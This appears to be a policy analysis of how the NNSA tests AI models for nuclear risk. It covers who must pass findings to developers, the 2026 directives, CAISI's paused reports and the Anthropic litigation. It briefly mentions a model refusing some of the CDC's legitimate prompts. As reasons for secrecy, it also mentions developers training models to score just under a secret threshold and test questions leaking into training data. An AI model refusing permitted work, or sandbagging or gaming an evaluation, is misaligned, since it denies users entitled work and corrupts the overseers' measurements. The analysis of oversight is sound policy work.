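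The reference warhead problem also has a close equivalent for AI models. A developer can easily prove that its deployed model is the one NNSA passed, because identical copies of a file have the same fingerprint. But whether that model is safe depends on how good NNSA's original test was. If the experts asked too few questions, or reused questions they had already asked ten times, an exact match would not establish that the deployed model is safe.

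## Who must pass findings on, and what happens when the channel closes

Every step after the first classified test depends on NNSA staying in touch with the developer. Neither of the two directives on AI and national security that President Trump issued in June 2026 requires the agency to tell a company what it found. A few months earlier, a dispute unrelated to nuclear findings had interrupted NNSA's work with Anthropic.

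### Whether anyone has to tell the developer

The October 2024 memorandum that instructed the Energy Department to test AI models came closest to creating a duty to pass findings on. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was to be the main point of contact for communicating the finding and any recommended mitigations to the developer. The memorandum set no deadline for doing so and did not specify how much the developer should be told.

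The memorandum set stricter rules for CAISI's own tests, requiring it to give developers feedback on the risks it found, and on suitable mitigations, before they released the model. Those tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and other non-nuclear risks. The memorandum left nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which was to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model and share the results with CAISI within another 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. At least once a year, the department also had to send the President a summary of each evaluation and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep Restricted Data from getting out. The memorandum did not guarantee developers a similar summary.

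Routing nuclear findings through CAISI also had a practical weakness, because its staff would have needed the right clearances to read them. Without those clearances, they could only have passed on someone else's summary and could not have answered questions about it. NNSA and Anthropic worked together directly to build their classifier. Still, a named contact gives a developer someone to ask when it has heard nothing.

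That clause no longer applies. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the whole memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old document as outdated and a burden on AI adoption. NNSA can presumably still test models, since it began testing Claude six months before the 2024 memorandum was issued. But the public text of the new memorandum does not assign anyone to tell developers about dangerous capabilities.

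It does leave room for a new channel. The Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology, for example from foreign copying. These partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint red teaming and help with vetting staff. Officials could use a partnership to pass on a nuclear finding, although that is not its stated purpose. The President also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. If the annex contains a rule entitling developers to hear nuclear findings, a developer without cleared staff could not read that rule.

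Agencies sometimes report a fault without any duty to, because they want to use the model themselves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic became aware of the problem, it worked with the government to solve it. NNSA also has a reason to want dangerous models fixed, since part of its job is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. But officials risk sanctions if they tell a developer too much and probably risk nothing if they say too little, so without a duty to speak, they will tend to be cautious.

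A developer could ask for such a duty in its testing agreement. For example, NNSA could promise to reply within 30 days of every test, stating either whether the model needs a fix or that it cannot answer. Even if NNSA could not answer, the company would know to send a cleared employee, if it has one. NNSA would have to work out the permitted replies with a classification reviewer beforehand, since declining to answer can itself reveal something. An agreement could not override the secrecy rules, but it could prevent a finding from going unsent because nobody was responsible for sending it. It is not public whether NNSA's agreements with Anthropic contain anything like this.

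### Whether the developer has to act

Neither June directive requires a developer to fix a model after a bad finding. Other laws may add duties, and a company can commit itself in advance, as Anthropic did when it included nuclear and radiological threats in the framework it published under California's transparency law.

The federal government has other ways to compel a company to act. When it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to shut off both models. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented. The Commerce Department relied on trade law, which was poorly suited to the purpose because it could restrict who used a model but gave Anthropic no instructions for making the model safer.

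The new national security memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. The requirement may influence a company that sells to the government, but it gives agencies no leverage to make a company without government contracts act on a nuclear finding.

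### Secret assessments under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's other June directive, Executive Order 14409, covers cyberattacks rather than nuclear weapons, but it deals with the same problem of secret test results. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

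Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, reads the order as also letting the director decide when to share an assessment. A developer who receives nothing could not use the order to demand an assessment in court, because it creates no enforceable rights. But participation is voluntary and the order rules out a mandatory licensing system, so a dissatisfied company could stop taking part.

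A nuclear version of this arrangement would probably give developers even less information. If NSA finds that a model can exploit a software flaw, the details become less dangerous once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the fix, so NSA could reasonably share them then. Fixing an AI model does not make a weapon design less sensitive, so the amount that seems appropriate to share about a nuclear finding may never increase.

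The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wants public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, since the order contains none.

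Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centers already work for the Pentagon. That relationship is also a weakness of the proposal, because an assessor that relies on Pentagon funding is independent of the developers but less so of NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. It might hesitate to tell a sponsor that its benchmark is poor.

The objection applies at least as well to nuclear testing, where NNSA's experts write the questions, judge the answers and advise on the fix. The nuclear weapons laboratories are federally funded research centers, but NNSA sponsors them, so hiring one as an assessor would not bring in an outsider. As a more modest check, experts at one laboratory could grade a sample of answers that another had already graded, without seeing the first set of grades. NNSA could then tell the developer how often the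 two agreed without revealing anything about weapons. If they agreed on only 70% of the answers, the developer would know to treat a severity rating with caution.

The case for secrecy is still strong. If NSA published its threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it and avoid giving early access. Someone planning an attack could learn which models the experts consider most capable. Test questions that become public can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect only memorization. Each additional assessor gives spies another place to steal the questions from. Budd, who wants the government to publish more of its AI research, also considers NSA's expertise critical for dealing with the security weaknesses of leading models.

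Most of these reasons for secrecy apply much less to the company whose model failed than to the public, since the company can sign an agreement and already knows more about the model than NSA does. The worry about training to the threshold does apply to developers, but NSA could describe a dangerous capability without revealing the threshold. Liu's proposal would preserve most of the secrecy, since the assessors would work in secure facilities.

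A secret process also requires more trust in the people running it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to federal agencies, conflicting views on regulation and the influence of outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Independent assessors would address some of that criticism even if the public never saw their work.

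### CAISI's public reports

A week after President Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Unnamed sources in the story said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, and the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites it.

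Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the head of the White House science office on June 30, asking them to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which American businesses could use to choose safer software. Gizmodo described a pause, while Budd wrote of an instruction to "cease" publishing, so it is unclear how long officials meant the restriction to last.

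The 2024 memorandum had kept nuclear risk out of CAISI's unclassified tests, so the restriction did not directly hide any nuclear findings. But CAISI's reports had shown that a government tester could name a model, publish what it found and let outsiders check the reasoning. Without those reports, the public depends more on companies to describe government tests, and a company can do so honestly while leaving out whatever makes it look bad. Within weeks of the restriction, Anthropic published the main account of how CAISI had tested the company's new safeguards before the export controls ended.

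CAISI has since changed its name. According to Anthropic (2026), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The 2026 break with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month transition for some, including the Pentagon. The Pentagon had wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

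An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. NNSA had also told its teams to "pause work" it funded if that work used Anthropic's AI, and had sent the company stop-work orders, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California later recorded. A stop-work order normally suspends work under a contract, so Anthropic evidently had at least one contract with NNSA. The court's account does not show whether the orders covered the classified tests or the classifier. A cautious manager would probably have paused the tests because they involve running the model, even though testing a model for danger is not the same as using it for government business.

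Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the President's directive or keeping any instruction based on it. The injunction took effect a week later, so NNSA's stop-work orders should have lapsed after about a month. But the injunction only restored the earlier situation. NNSA did not have to schedule another test and could still end a contract for ordinary lawful reasons.

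In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond, which made the Energy Department's order to stop using the company's products unlawful. During the case, the government pointed out that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which Lin attributed to her injunction. Any contract with NNSA therefore probably survived until late August, although an agency can leave a contract in place and do no work under it.

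The Pentagon won a separate case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had lawfully labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions. Two weeks before the ruling, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

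The appeals court's decision does not cover the Energy Department, but it might still affect NNSA's laboratories, which also do work for the Pentagon and might have to keep Claude out of that work. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether classified testing of Claude resumed after April.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in April, and CAISI was testing its safeguards by June. So the President's directive did not close every channel, and an agency that wanted to keep testing could still do so. Whether NNSA kept testing matters because the directive applied only to the government. Members of the public could still use Claude, and the nuclear tests exist to find out what they could do with it.

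### What a developer can keep running alone

If NNSA stopped helping, Anthropic could keep running its nuclear classifier because it built and operates the classifier itself. It could also keep correcting false alarms about the news, as it had done without NNSA before. But it could not get NNSA's approval for a new risk indicator, ask an expert about a difficult technical conversation, or find out whether a new model had learned something dangerous.

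The effect would be gradual and hard to notice. Suppose that, a year after the last update, a tenth of concerning conversations involve topics that were not on the original list, and the classifier catches only half of those. Its real detection rate would fall from 94.8% to about 90%, but Anthropic's old test prompts would still give 94.8%. If the nuclear tests had stopped in February, they would also have missed Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in October.

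If the channel closed, a cleared employee could still use what they remembered of earlier findings, but would learn nothing about later models. A company in that position would be sensible to leave its nuclear safeguards unchanged, even if they annoy some legitimate users, because nobody can tell it which safeguards it could safely relax.

Rebuilding the relationship could take much longer than breaking it. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. If a company lost its clearance because of a dispute, several generations of models might appear before cleared staff could work on classified projects again.

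The June memorandum offers some protection against this. When agencies end contracts under it, an agency head may make exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence. NNSA's tests seem to fit the first of these well. The agency head must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. However, exceptions are optional, and an agency head who has just watched the President denounce a company may not want to sign one.

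Safety testing would be more secure if it did not depend on whether the government wants to buy the product. NNSA and a developer could put their tests in a separate agreement that involves no payment and requires either side to give, say, 90 days' notice before withdrawing. NNSA could use that time to finish any test already under way and give the developer whatever it was allowed to share. A President could still order the agency to stop, but officials would be less likely to end the tests by accident when cancelling ordinary software contracts.

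### What the public can still see

Outsiders learn about nuclear testing mainly from the documents that companies publish with their models. In May 2025, Anthropic said that NNSA tested its models and gave it "high-level metrics." In its later summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reports results on chemical and biological weapons, AI research, and the risk that a model will act in ways the company did not intend, but no nuclear results.

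Anthropic's chemical and biological results show that a company can publish what it tested for weapons risk, what it left out and why. Anthropic treats both models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It ran four automated tests on Haiku 5.5, which did at least roughly as well as Claude Sonnet 5 but worse than Claude Opus 5. It says it held no trials with human experts because Haiku 5.5 is not among its most capable models.

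A model may have been tested for nuclear risk even if its summary reports no nuclear result, because the summaries are shortened from longer system cards. At the front of the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes extra safeguards in risky subjects "such as biology and cybersecurity," so the safeguards may cover other subjects too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives no nuclear rating at the front, which is equally inconclusive. Anthropic did not publish NNSA's results even when the two were working closely together, so its documents might look much the same whether the agency tested every new model or none.

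One added sentence in each system card would clear up most of the confusion: "NNSA tested this version of the model in August, with its safeguards on, and we have received the agency's advice." The sentence would not reveal any questions, answers or scores. If a later card left it out, readers would know that the tests had stopped. An adversary might then try that model first, but could do so anyway, and an untested model is not necessarily dangerous. Customers, members of Congress and other developers would at least know that the channel had closed, and could ask why.
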